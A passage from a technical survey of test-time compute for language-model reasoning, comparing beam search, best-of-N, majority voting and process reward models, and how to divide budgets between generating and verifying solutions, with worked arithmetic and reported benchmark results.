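The generators in these failure studies all appeared in 2024 or earlier, and the largest losses came from early 7-billion-parameter models with verifiers of the same size. With newer Qwen3 generators, both Xu and colleagues' beam search and the Gambit system gave more accurate answers than independent sampling. But that beam search had only 16 candidates, and both results concern submitted answers, so they don't show whether pruning still lowers coverage in these models.

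## Matching the search method and budget to problem difficulty

Beam search can find a solution that a weak generator would rarely reach alone. But on an easy problem that most samples get right, it can select a wrong answer that the PRM scores too highly. Several research groups have therefore tried to choose the search method, and sometimes the budget, for each problem.

### Compute-optimal allocation

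Compute-optimal allocation means choosing, for each problem and budget, the settings with the highest expected accuracy. Snell and colleagues proposed it in the paper that compared beam search, lookahead search and best-of-N at equal cost. The best settings for problem q with a budget of N samples are

θ*(q, N) = the θ that maximises P(y = y*(q)),

where y is the answer submitted with settings θ and budget N, and y*(q) is the correct answer. θ covers everything the user can set, such as the search method, the number of continuations M and the lookahead depth k. Suppose that on one problem, with 16 samples, best-of-N submits the right answer in 60% of runs and beam search with M = 4 does so in 70%. The formula then picks beam search. With 256 samples, or on another problem, it may pick best-of-N.

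The formula determines only how to use the budget already set for each problem. Whether to move samples from one problem to another is a separate decision.

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because it requires the correct answer and many trial runs of every method on the same problem. Snell and colleagues approximated it by sorting problems into groups of similar difficulty:

1. The generator writes 2,048 solutions to each of the 500 test problems.
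2. A program ranks the problems by the share of correct solutions and divides them into five groups of 100.
3. In each group, the researchers use half of the problems to find the most accurate method at each budget, and measure that method's accuracy on the other half. They then swap the halves and average the two results.

Users' questions come without an answer key, so the study also grouped questions by difficulty without one, by averaging the PRM's final scores over the same 2,048 solutions. Groups based on the generator's success rate were better than MATH's own difficulty labels at predicting which method would help.

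Because of the swap, a problem never affects the choice of method used on it. Each choice is based on only 50 problems, so some may have been wrong, but wrong choices would lower the measured gain.

### What worked at each level

Snell and colleagues compared best-of-N with beam search (M = 4) at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 samples. In the two easiest groups of problems, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth groups, beam search was consistently more accurate than best-of-N. In the hardest group, neither method made much progress.

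They suggest that on easy problems the PRM is mostly right, so a stronger search mainly amplifies its quirks. On harder problems the generator seldom finds the answer unaided, so guidance helps. Low success rates explain the result for the hardest group. If the generator solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 256 samples contain a correct solution only 23% of the time. The PRM can't help much either, because its training labels came from 16 completions per step. At a step with a 1% chance of success, all 16 fail 85% of the time, so it usually gets the same label as a hopeless step.

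Choosing the best method for each difficulty group gave about the same accuracy with 16 samples per problem as best-of-N gave with 64. At larger budgets, this approach kept improving when it used true difficulty but lost some of its advantage when it used the PRM's estimates, possibly because a PRM that overrates wrong solutions to a problem also makes that problem look easy.

The paper's abstract reports a more than fourfold gain in efficiency, while its discussion reports a two- to fourfold gain. For search, the adaptive rule nearly matched best-of-N with a quarter of the compute, but only at some budgets. The evidence is stronger for a second method, in which a specially trained generator revises its own earlier answers. With this method, the adaptive rule using 64 samples beat best-of-N using 256. Easy problems did best with the whole budget in one chain of revisions, while harder ones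 did best with several chains, presumably because a first attempt at a hard problem more often takes the wrong approach altogether.

The main objection is that Snell and colleagues didn't count the compute used to estimate difficulty as part of the budget. Sampling 2,048 solutions to decide how to use the next 16 takes 32 times as many samples as best-of-64. They acknowledge this and say that the same samples could also serve as attempts at the problem, but someone who already has 2,048 scored solutions has little reason to start a search with 16 more. They also suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone, which would take almost no compute per problem, but they didn't test it. Their result is best read as an estimate of what adaptive allocation could gain if estimating difficulty took no compute.

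### Generator size and the choice of PRM

Dividing problems into five equal groups by difficulty works poorly for strong generators. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct solves 76.2% of the MATH-500 problems in more than 80% of attempts, so at least three of its five groups would contain only problems this easy. They instead use fixed thresholds, calling a problem easy if the generator solves it in 50% to 100% of attempts, medium at 10% to 50%, and hard at 0% to 10%. With these thresholds, the same problem can be hard for a small model and easy for a large one.

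They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 generators with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and these methods worked best:

| Generator size | Easy problems | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 7 billion | best-of-N | beam search | beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | DVTS | DVTS | beam search |
| 72 billion | best-of-N | best-of-N | best-of-N |

The results for small generators agree with those of Snell and colleagues. Liu and colleagues explain the last row by saying that large models reason well enough not to need a verifier at every step. Large models also make fewer mistakes, so a PRM that interrupts a good solution does relatively more harm.

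The table assumes a good PRM. Best-of-N usually beat search with the PRMs that transferred badly to other generators. Liu and colleagues therefore add the PRM to the formula, so that the best settings depend on the problem, the budget and the PRM. This means a rule worked out with one PRM may fail with another.

The benefit of choosing well shrinks as the generator improves. These are their results on MATH-500:

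| Generator | Single attempt | Majority vote | Best method found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% |

With search, a 7-billion-parameter generator comes within a point of one ten times its size. However, its score varied with the size of the PRM, from 88.0% with a PRM of its own size to 91.0% with a 72-billion-parameter PRM.

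### When a small model beats a large one

In the best-known result from the same paper, Llama-3.2-3B with search solved 75.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-405B, 135 times its size, solved 71.4%. On AIME 2024, the 3B model solved nine of the 30 problems and the 405B model solved seven. With 512 samples, the 1B model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, narrowly beating the 405B model, but it solved only three AIME problems.

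What such a comparison shows depends on what counts as cost. Snell and colleagues had set out the arithmetic for a model about 14 times larger than theirs. Training a model takes about 6 operations per parameter for each training token, and running it takes about 2 per parameter for each generated token. If the large model has m times as many parameters, a small model with the same total compute can use

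m + 3(m − 1)/R

times its normal inference compute, where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it was trained on. The second term is the saving on training, converted into inference. For m = 14, the three values of R in the paper give:

| R | Inference compute available to the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | 258 times its normal amount |
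| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | 16 times |

Under light use, the small model with search did better on easy and medium problems. On hard problems or under heavy use, the larger model usually did better. The formula counts only the tokens the generator produces. The PRM in these experiments was a fine-tuned copy of the generator, so scoring each token once would roughly double the small model's inference compute.

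Liu and colleagues follow the same method and report 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations of inference for the 3B model and 4.25 × 10¹⁷ for the 405B model. At 2 operations per parameter, the small model's figure corresponds to about 100,000 generated tokens per problem, or 256 solutions of 400 tokens each. It therefore seems to leave out the PRM. If the PRM reads every token once, the totals change as follows:

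| PRM size | 3B model plus PRM | Compared with the 405B model |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.7 times |
| 1.5 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 times |
| 7 billion | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.4 times |
| 72 billion | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ | 18 times |

The small model takes less compute to run only if the PRM is also very small. Liu and colleagues also report that the small model needs 100 to 1,000 times less compute in total, but almost all of that difference comes from training. That difference matters to someone deciding which model to train, but not to someone choosing between two existing models.

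The 405B model also had only one attempt per problem. A majority vote over a few attempts would probably have raised its score, as it did for every model in the earlier table. The comparison therefore shows that search can make up for a large difference in model size, but it doesn't show that a small model with search is better than a large one that also uses search.

Liu and colleagues may also have chosen their settings on the test problems. Snell and colleagues chose settings on one half of each group and tested them on the other, but Liu and colleagues don't describe any separate problems for choosing among their seven PRMs and three search methods. Picking the best of 21 results on the same 500 problems favours lucky results. If all 21 combinations were equally good and their errors independent, the best one would look about 3.7 points better than it is, which is most of the 4.2-point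 lead over the 405B model. The real bias is probably much smaller, because the combinations differ in quality and share the same problems. In the VG-Search experiments, choosing settings on the test problems added only 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues also report 78.2% for the same 3B model in another table, so its lead is uncertain by a few points in either direction. The 3B model's improvement over its single attempt, which solved 41.4%, is far too large for luck to explain.

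### Moving samples from easy to medium problems

So far every problem has had the same number of samples. Moving samples between problems can raise accuracy without raising the total number of samples. In an example with 480 samples for 30 problems, the generator succeeds in 60% of attempts on ten easy problems, 10% on ten medium ones, and 0.1% on ten hard ones. A perfect checker picks out any correct solution, so accuracy equals coverage.

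| Allocation | Samples per easy problem | Per medium problem | Per hard problem | Expected problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16 | 16 | 16 | 18.3 |
| Easy to medium | 5 | 27 | 16 | 19.5 |
| Easy to hard | 5 | 16 | 27 | 18.3 |
| Best possible | 7 | 41 | 0 | 19.9 |

An easy problem is almost certain to be solved with 16 samples, and still has a 99% chance with 5. Moving the other 11 samples to a medium problem raises its chance from 81% to 94%. Moving them to a hard problem raises its chance only from 1.6% to 2.7%, a gain only slightly larger than the loss on the easy problem.

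If each sample solves a problem with probability p, then taking one more after N samples raises the chance of solving it by p(1 − p)^N, the probability that the first N fail and the new one succeeds. For a fixed budget, the expected number of problems solved is highest when this gain is about equal across the problems that receive samples. The gain is 0.6% for both the easy problems at N = 5 and the medium ones at N = 27, so moving samples between those two groups would not help. For the hard problems it never exceeds 0.1%, so the best allocation gives them no samples.

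An imperfect verifier can reverse this result. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and the program submits an accepted solution at random. The formula for the precision ceiling then limits accuracy on the medium problems to 33.3%, and 16 samples already reach 33.1%. Moving 11 samples from each easy problem to a medium one gains about 0.02 solved problems among the medium ones and loses about 0.07 among the easy ones. A good allocation therefore has to account for the verifier's errors as well as the problem's difficulty.

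### Setting the budget from a calibrated PRM

A PRM trained as a value function offers a cheap estimate of difficulty, because it can score a question before the generator has written anything. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use this score to set the number of samples. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed to include at least one correct solution with probability C is

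N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. For C = 99%, a problem with p = 0.5 needs 7 samples and one with p = 0.1 needs 44. The formula is the coverage formula solved for N, so it guarantees a correct candidate but not a correct selection.

PRM scores are usually far too optimistic for setting the sample budget. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and C = 99%, the formula gave an average of 1.04 samples per MATH-500 problem because the PRM rated nearly every question as almost certain to be solved. The average was the same for all six generators, since the PRM scores the question without information about which model will answer it. Overestimates like these do no harm in ordinary best-of-N, which uses only the ranking of the scores.

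Park and colleagues correct the PRM's scores separately for each generator. They complete partial solutions to 500 training questions many times and record the share of completions that succeed. They then train a new output layer on the PRM to predict a cautious estimate of the chance of success, set so that the true chance should fall below it only 10% of the time. Training penalizes an estimate that is too high nine times as much as one that is too low by the same amount. Caution makes sense because an overestimate leaves a problem with too few samples, while an underestimate only wastes some.

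The table compares best-of-64 with the adaptive method on MATH-500.

| Generator | Single attempt | 64 samples | Adaptive, original PRM | Adaptive, calibrated PRM | Average samples, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 15 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 20 |

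With the original PRM, the adaptive method is no better than a single attempt. With the calibrated one, it loses 0.7 to 2.2 points across the six generators and uses a third to three quarters fewer samples. The table doesn't show how much of this saving comes from adapting to each problem. Best-of-N accuracy usually levels off as samples are added, so a fixed budget of 15 or 20 samples might lose little too. The method did use about four times as many samples on MATH's hardest level as on its easiest.

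On 60 AIME problems it saved almost nothing, because it aims for the same coverage on every problem and so gives the largest budget to those with the lowest chance of success. As the 30-problem example shows, someone who wants the most correct answers from a fixed total should give the hardest problems the smallest budget. Park and colleagues mention that a system could instead decline to answer them or pass them to a stronger model.

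They also adapted beam search by changing how many continuations each surviving partial solution received in each round. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH-500, accuracy rose from 70.2% with full beam search to 85.4% with the adapted version, which used 40% as many generations. Ordinary best-of-64 reached 82.4%, so full beam search was hurting accuracy, and pruning less aggressively may have mattered more than matching the budget to the problem.

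### Searching for the best score instead of the best average

Because best-of-N submits only the top-scoring candidate, the highest scores that a partial solution can lead to matter more than their average. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, choose partial solutions by predicting the best score that further sampling will produce:

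1. The generator writes K openings of 100 tokens each.
2. It completes each opening m times, and an outcome reward model scores the results.
3. For each opening, the program fits the upper end of a normal curve to the top tenth of the scores. This gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ.
4. It predicts the best of N scores as μ + σ × E(N), where E(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.
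5. It spends the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest prediction and submits the best-scoring solution.

Suppose opening A has μ = 1.0 and σ = 0.5, and opening B has μ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0. A is better on average, but with 100 samples, E(N) is about 2.5, so the predicted best scores are 2.25 for A and 3.0 for B. The program therefore continues B.

With Llama-3.2-1B and 1,000 samples per problem, the best scores on the 30 AIME 2024 problems totaled 120.2, compared with 92.9 for best-of-N. In a separate test with 500 samples, choosing openings by their predicted best score gave 91.2, and choosing them by their average gave 61.5.

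These scores come from a reward model, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. A method that looks for the highest scores is especially exposed to verifier exploitation, because an opening whose completions sometimes score very high may be one that the reward model sometimes misjudges. The estimates are also rough. In one tested setting, m was 40, so the program fitted the curve to four scores.

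Li and colleagues also propose dividing a fixed total of samples among problems. The program runs a small pilot on each problem to predict how its best score will grow, then chooses the allocation with the largest predicted sum. This is the same calculation as in the 30-problem example, but with scores instead of solved problems, so samples go to problems whose scores vary widely. It also has the same weakness, because an answer with a higher score may still be wrong.

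### Learning the settings from feedback

*UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) converts each question's text into a vector and uses it to predict how well each combination of generator and search settings will do, so it doesn't need to sample solutions to measure difficulty. It usually picks the combination with the highest prediction, but adds a bonus for combinations it has rarely tried. After each question, it updates its predictions using the answer's correctness, the PRM's score and the compute spent. That compute includes running the PRM and moving data in memory, which a count of samples leaves out.

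In one test, the generator was always Qwen3-0.6B and the system chose only the search settings, prioritizing accuracy. It solved 48.1% of 160 mathematics problems, compared with 42.3% for random settings, using about a third of the compute. Choosing the best settings for each problem in hindsight would have solved 59.1%. No method could close that whole gap, because with dozens of settings, one will often succeed by luck. The main comparison also omits the best single setting for all problems, so it doesn't show how much using the question's text helped. The system also needs feedback on whether its answers were right, which is available with unit tests but not for most users' questions.

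### Planning from a small labelled pilot

Iyengar takes the verifier's errors into account from the start. The planner, called SPLIT, makes one plan for a whole collection of tasks instead of estimating the difficulty of each new problem:

1. The generators write a pilot set of samples, usually 32 per task, for tasks with known answers.
2. The program estimates how solve rates vary between tasks, how often the verifier errs, and how strongly different generators fail on the same tasks.
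3. It uses the success formula behind the precision ceiling to predict the accuracy of every affordable plan. A plan specifies the generators, the number of samples and how strictly or how often to verify.
4. It picks the plan with the highest prediction and uses it on new tasks.

Iyengar fitted the planner on half of the tasks and tested it on the other half, using mathematics, science, programming and software-engineering benchmarks. In each setting, the best version of the planner came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best plan in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The table shows the average loss in percentage points for rules that choose among generators.

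| Rule | MATH, simulated verifier | CodeContests, real tests |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Always use the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.94 |
| Mix all models equally | 16.73 | 2.33 |
| Use the most accurate model per unit of cost | 19.81 | 3.74 |

The large losses on MATH are partly due to the experiment applying the rules so literally. At the smallest budget, always using the strongest model produced no answers because even one sample exceeded the budget, while the planner drew three samples from a smaller model and solved 36% of the problems. Most people would have switched to the smaller model too. With real tests on CodeContests, the planner's lead over always using the strongest model was small enough to be due to chance.

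The planner can choose a good plan even when its forecasts are inaccurate. On MATH, its largest forecasting error averaged 11.1 points, but most of that error was the same for every plan, so it didn't change their ranking. Leaving out the tendency of generators to fail on the same tasks changed the ranking and raised the loss from 0.54 to 1.69 points.

The best filter strictness also depends on the budget. On a set of real software issues, an agent fixed 32.5% with one attempt. Discarding patches that a verifier scored below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the agent had no second attempt to replace a rejected correct patch. The planner used no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one from four attempts onwards. Its loss was 0.33 points in the version where the verifier's accuracy could vary between issues, and 2.36 points in the version where accuracy was the same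 for every issue. Choosing between the two versions automatically gave a loss of 0.56 points, which is a fairer guide to what a user could expect.

The "0.02 to 0.8" range therefore depends partly on knowing which version to use. The pilot must also resemble the later tasks and generators, and someone has to supply its correct answers.

Iyengar tested another method that moves samples between tasks without estimating difficulty beforehand. Once the verifier accepts a solution, the program stops working on that task and gives its unused samples to unsolved tasks. In simulations based on measured solve rates for CodeContests, this raised success by about half a point on average, roughly to the level of the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. The gain was small because no generator ever solved most of the tasks.

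In the 30-problem example, which has a perfect checker, the same method does better than every allocation in the table. If the program draws one sample at a time for each unsolved problem, it uses about 17 of the 480 samples on the easy problems and solves about 20.1 problems in expectation. But with an imperfect verifier, a wrong solution that passes also ends work on its problem. A PRM needs a cut-off score before it can be used this way, and a cut-off that is too low would stop work earliest on the problems where the PRM is most overconfident.

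## Dividing compute between generating and checking

Measuring a budget in sampled solutions leaves out the compute used to check them. This omission matters little for majority voting, which only compares final answers. It matters more for a PRM, and more still for a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, because the compute used for checking could have generated more solutions.

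### The price of a check

A scoring PRM processes each solution once, which roughly doubles the compute if the PRM is as large as the generator. It adds much less to the running time because it can process all the tokens at once, while the generator produces them one after another.

A written check is both slow and expensive. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, express its price in solutions. If a check takes λ times as many tokens as a solution, and the same model does both jobs, then S solutions with V checks each cost

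C = S × (1 + λV).

With λ = 1, checking a solution once takes as much compute as writing another one. Singhi and colleagues set λ to 1 or 2, based on the maximum lengths they allowed, but it was about 7.7 for the written verifications in the T1 experiments. The formula counts only written tokens, so it omits the compute needed to read a solution before checking it. Reading adds about one more unit per solution, which matters most when there are few checks.

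### One budget, several plans

Suppose the compute budget is 64 units, λ = 1, and the generator solves the problem in 30% of attempts. The budget covers 64 solutions and a vote that takes no extra compute, 32 solutions with one check each, or 8 solutions with seven checks each.

Whether the vote is right depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If no wrong answer appears in more than 10% of samples, the vote is right more than 95% of the time and checking would waste compute. If one wrong answer appears in 40% of samples, the vote is right only about 17% of the time.

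For the other plans, suppose a single check accepts 90% of correct solutions and 20% of wrong ones. A solution passes if most of its checks accept it, and the program submits one of the passing solutions at random. The table adds two more ways to spend the same 64 units.

| Plan | Coverage | Accuracy, independent check errors | Accuracy, every check repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 solutions, 1 check each | over 99.9% | 66% | 66% |
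| 16 solutions, 3 checks each | 99.7% | 80% | 66% |
| 8 solutions, 7 checks each | 94% | 89% | 65% |
| 4 solutions, 15 checks each | 76% | 76% | 58% |

If the errors are independent, seven checks lower the false positive rate from 20% to 3.3%, which outweighs the loss of coverage. With fifteen checks, too few solutions remain. If every check repeats the first verdict, the extra checks don't help. Real verifiers fall between these two cases. Longer checks also reduce the number of solutions, so at λ = 2 the same budget allows only four solutions with seven checks each.

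### Step verifiers that write out their reasoning

The verifier in *GenPRM* checks a solution one step at a time:

1. It writes an analysis of the step in ordinary language.
2. It writes a Python program that tests the step.
3. An interpreter runs the program and adds the output to the text.
4. The verifier answers "Yes" or "No". The probability it gives to "Yes" is the step's score.

To use more compute, the system samples several such checks and averages their scores. Training took 23,000 examples, with analyses and programs written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. These are the F1 scores for finding the first wrong step in ProcessBench:

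| Size | One check | Eight checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 billion | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| 32 billion | 77.6 | 82.6 |

A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately scored 60.0, so the written reasoning made a large difference. Most of the benefit came from the prose rather than the code, since the 7B verifier that writes out its reasoning scored 79.3 without code and 80.5 with it, using eight checks. QwQ-32B scored 83.7, higher than any of the verifiers trained on its checks.

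With eight checks, the 7B model also beat a 72B scoring PRM, which reached 78.3. But a smaller verifier doesn't necessarily use less compute. If a solution has 500 tokens and each check has 2,000, writing eight checks with the 7B model takes about three times as many operations as reading the solution once with the 72B model.

Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, started from models that already write long reasoning chains. Without further training, these models were unreliable verifiers. Changing a few words of the instructions could change the F1 score by 3 to 4 points, and some checks repeated themselves or attempted the problem again instead of giving a verdict. The researchers therefore sampled checks from QwQ-32B-Preview and kept 1,000 that were reasonably short and agreed with the human labels on every step, using about 8,000 step labels in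 total. Fine-tuning on these checks produced ThinkPRM, whose checks are usually between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long.

In beam search on 100 MATH problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM was about 5 points more accurate than a scoring PRM built from the same base model and trained on 712,000 step labels. Averaging four checks added more than 5 points. The 14-billion-parameter version also did better outside mathematics, by 8% on 86 physics questions (about seven questions) and 4.5% on 200 programming problems (about nine problems). Each verifier received the same number of solutions, but compute was not held equal, so these comparisons don't show that written checks were the best use of the budget.

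ThinkPRM can write several separate checks and average their scores, or it can extend a single check after a prompt such as "Let's verify again". With the same token budget, the two methods worked about equally well, though separate checks did slightly better in some cases. Separate checks can also run at the same time, so they are the better choice when speed matters.

Scores from written checks tend to cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it harder to rank solutions that all pass. Khalifa and colleagues also found that once ThinkPRM calls one step wrong, it becomes more likely to call later steps wrong. Guided search uses even more compute if the verifier starts again from the first step in every round. A ten-step solution then takes 55 step checks instead of 10.

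### When checking begins to pay

Singhi and colleagues compared written checks with a majority vote at equal compute. Their verifiers scored whole solutions rather than individual steps, but compute is calculated the same way. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A version of the same model, fine-tuned on checks written by GPT-4o, checked each solution up to 32 times.

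When Singhi and colleagues counted the compute used for checks, the vote was better at small budgets and checking was better only at large ones. With 32 checks per solution, checking matched the vote with a quarter as many solutions, but at λ = 2 each of those solutions used 65 units of compute instead of one. The table shows how much more compute checking needed than the vote.

| Generator and verifier | Problems | To match the vote | To reach the reported gain | Gain over the vote |
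|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | almost double |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted verifier | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted verifier | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

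The vote stopped improving at around 128 solutions in the main experiment, so the crossover, at eight times that compute, is roughly 1,000 units per problem. Few applications use that much compute on one question. Checking is worthwhile at that point, despite the compute it takes, because more votes no longer help. It also helps more on difficult problems, with a relative gain over the vote of up to 30% on MATH's hardest level.

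Some of the gains are small for the size of the tests. On AIME 2025, which has 30 problems, 2.5% is less than one problem. Verifier quality also matters, since a prompted Llama-3.1-8B needed up to 16 times as much compute as the fine-tuned version to reach the same accuracy. A verifier that is better or uses less compute would therefore move the crossover to a smaller budget. *GenPRM* shows the same crossover on 2023 AMC problems, where step checks overtake voting only at large token budgets.

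To divide a budget between solutions and checks, Singhi and colleagues found the most accurate combination at each budget and fitted a curve to the results:

best number of solutions ∝ C^0.57, and best number of checks per solution ∝ C^0.39.

As compute increases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. With 16 times the compute, the best plan has about 4.9 times as many solutions and 2.9 times as many checks of each. The product of these two factors is close to 16 because total compute is roughly proportional to solutions times checks per solution. These values come from one generator and verifier on MATH, but the best number of solutions also grew faster in further experiments with other models.

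### When repeated checks repeat the mistake

Taking a majority vote over several checks makes the more likely verdict even more likely, so a wrong solution that fools most checks becomes more likely to be accepted. With seven independent checks, a wrong solution that fools a single check 70% of the time passes the majority vote 87% of the time, while one that fools a single check 30% of the time passes only 13% of the time.

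Whether this lowers accuracy depends on what happens to correct solutions. Iyengar proves that k checks lower the precision ceiling on a problem exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

where F_k and T_k are the shares of wrong and correct solutions that pass a majority of k checks. In other words, repeated checks lower the ceiling if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

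Iyengar tested this with eight language models as judges, picking one at random for each check of a whole solution. On MATH-500, going from one check to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. The share of correct answers accepted rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of only 1.026. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so using different models didn't make the errors independent. Using nine checks instead of one lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems and hardly changed overall accuracy.

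On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine checks reduced accepted wrong answers by a quarter and increased accepted correct ones by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 points with 4 solutions per question, 3.3 points with 16, and 4.8 points with 64. These comparisons keep the number of solutions fixed, so they don't account for the compute used by the extra checks.

Iyengar also compared rules for dividing a fixed amount of compute between generating and checking solutions, where each check took as much compute as generating a solution. The table shows how many percentage points worse each rule did than the best division in hindsight.

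| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a small labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Grow solutions and checks by the fitted exponents | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one check | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Iyengar made the second rule by adapting the exponents to judges and models that Singhi and colleagues didn't study, so its loss on GPQA doesn't contradict their result. The loss does show that the best division of compute depends on the verifier's errors. A pilot can measure these errors by checking each solution several times and comparing how often wrong and correct solutions pass.

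### Checking fewer steps and fewer candidates

Many checks have little chance of changing which solution the program selects. Checking every step of sixteen ten-step solutions takes 160 checks, though a few may be enough to show that some of the solutions are poor. *GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) treats the choice of what to check next as a bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly among options whose value is uncertain. The method uses each result to decide where another check would be most informative. It also shares information between related steps, so a check in one solution can improve the estimate for another. It stops when it can identify the best K solutions with a chosen level of confidence.

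GICA matched the accuracy of checking every step on three mathematics benchmarks, with two generators and two reasoning verifiers. It used 4.6 times fewer verifier calls and ran 4.5 times faster than competing bandit methods. Both figures compare GICA with other adaptive methods, so they don't measure the saving over checking every step. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues instead shorten the checks, using a verifier that can switch between a quick check and a slow one.

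Another approach is to rank candidates with a cheap scorer and save the expensive verifier for the most promising ones. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out when a candidate is worth verifying. Writing and scoring one candidate costs c, verifying it costs v, and h is the chance that a candidate with its score will pass. The best rule is to verify whenever h exceeds a threshold t, which solves

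v × (average of max(h − t, 0) over candidates) = t × c.

The expected compute needed to find a solution that passes is then v/t. Suppose generating a candidate takes c = 1 unit of compute and verifying one takes v = 10. One in ten candidates gets a high score, and these pass 50% of the time, while the rest pass 5% of the time. The threshold t is 0.25, so the program verifies only the high-scoring candidates and spends 40 units on average. Verifying every candidate would take about 116. If verification took only 0.5 units, the threshold would drop to about 0.03, which is below the 5% pass rate of the low-scoring candidates, so the program should verify every candidate.

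In practice, nobody knows h for a new problem, so the paper's algorithm, ADAP, works in rounds with growing budgets. In each round, it generates new solutions, ranks all the unverified ones and verifies those at the top, stopping when one passes. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the expected compute is at most 154 times the optimum, provided that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. This condition is equivalent to a concave ROC curve, and a scorer that overrates a group of wrong solutions violates it.

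ADAP's measured results are much better than its guarantee. On problems for which the generator had produced at least one correct solution, a fixed plan large enough to solve even the hardest problem used at least 2.9 times as much compute as ADAP on HMMT mathematics problems and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench. With the same average compute as ADAP, the best fixed plan succeeded in 74.4% of trials on HMMT and 88% on LiveCodeBench. Choosing the numbers of solutions and verifications for each LiveCodeBench problem in hindsight would have used about a quarter as much compute as ADAP.

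These experiments used answer keys and hidden tests as verifiers, which ADAP treats as exact. If a written check were used instead, the program would stop at the first solution that passed the check, even if that solution was wrong, and the precision ceiling would apply again.

### Reading the generator's hidden states

A PRM reads text that the generator has already processed. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) avoids this repetition by reusing the generator's hidden states. Its verifier takes the hidden state at the end of each step, passes the sequence through a two-layer transformer, averages the outputs and gives the whole solution one score. The verifier is an outcome reward model, even though its input is divided into steps, because it learns from final-answer labels to score correct solutions above wrong ones for the same problem.

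HSRM has about 2 million parameters, 3,500 times fewer than a 7-billion-parameter PRM. It also processes one item per step instead of one per token, so it uses about 100,000 times fewer operations to score each solution. This saves a larger share of the total compute when the generator is smaller. With a 14B generator, the compute needed to write eight solutions and score them with a 7B PRM would be enough for about 12 solutions if scoring took almost no compute. With a 1.7B generator, it would be enough for about 41.

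Li and Zhu used HSRM, a verifier that reads hidden states, to choose among eight solutions from Qwen3 generators with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. HSRM nearly matched Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on GSM8K, but the PRM did better on harder benchmarks, especially AIME. On GSM8K with the smallest generator, HSRM selected a correct solution for 86.3% of problems, compared with 82.2% for a verifier of similar size that read only the text. Using only the last hidden state gave 86.1%, so the state at the end of the solution contained most of the useful information.

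Reading more of the generator's output can make ranking worse. When Qwen3 wrote a long reasoning chain before its answer, HSRM ranked solutions better if it read only the part after the chain. With the 4B generator on MATH-500, HSRM scored a correct solution above a wrong one for the same problem 88% of the time when it read only that part, compared with 67% when it read everything.

HSRM requires access to the generator's hidden states, must be trained on each generator's own solutions, and scores only finished solutions. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Probing Internal States of Large Language Models*, Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2026) use hidden states to score individual steps, so a guided search can use the scores. They report that their scorer, which has fewer than 10 million parameters, scores steps at least as well as PRMs do.

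### Compute and waiting time

Two methods can use the same number of operations but keep a user waiting for very different lengths of time. Separate solutions can run in parallel, as can separate checks of one solution, but beam search has to pause after every step.

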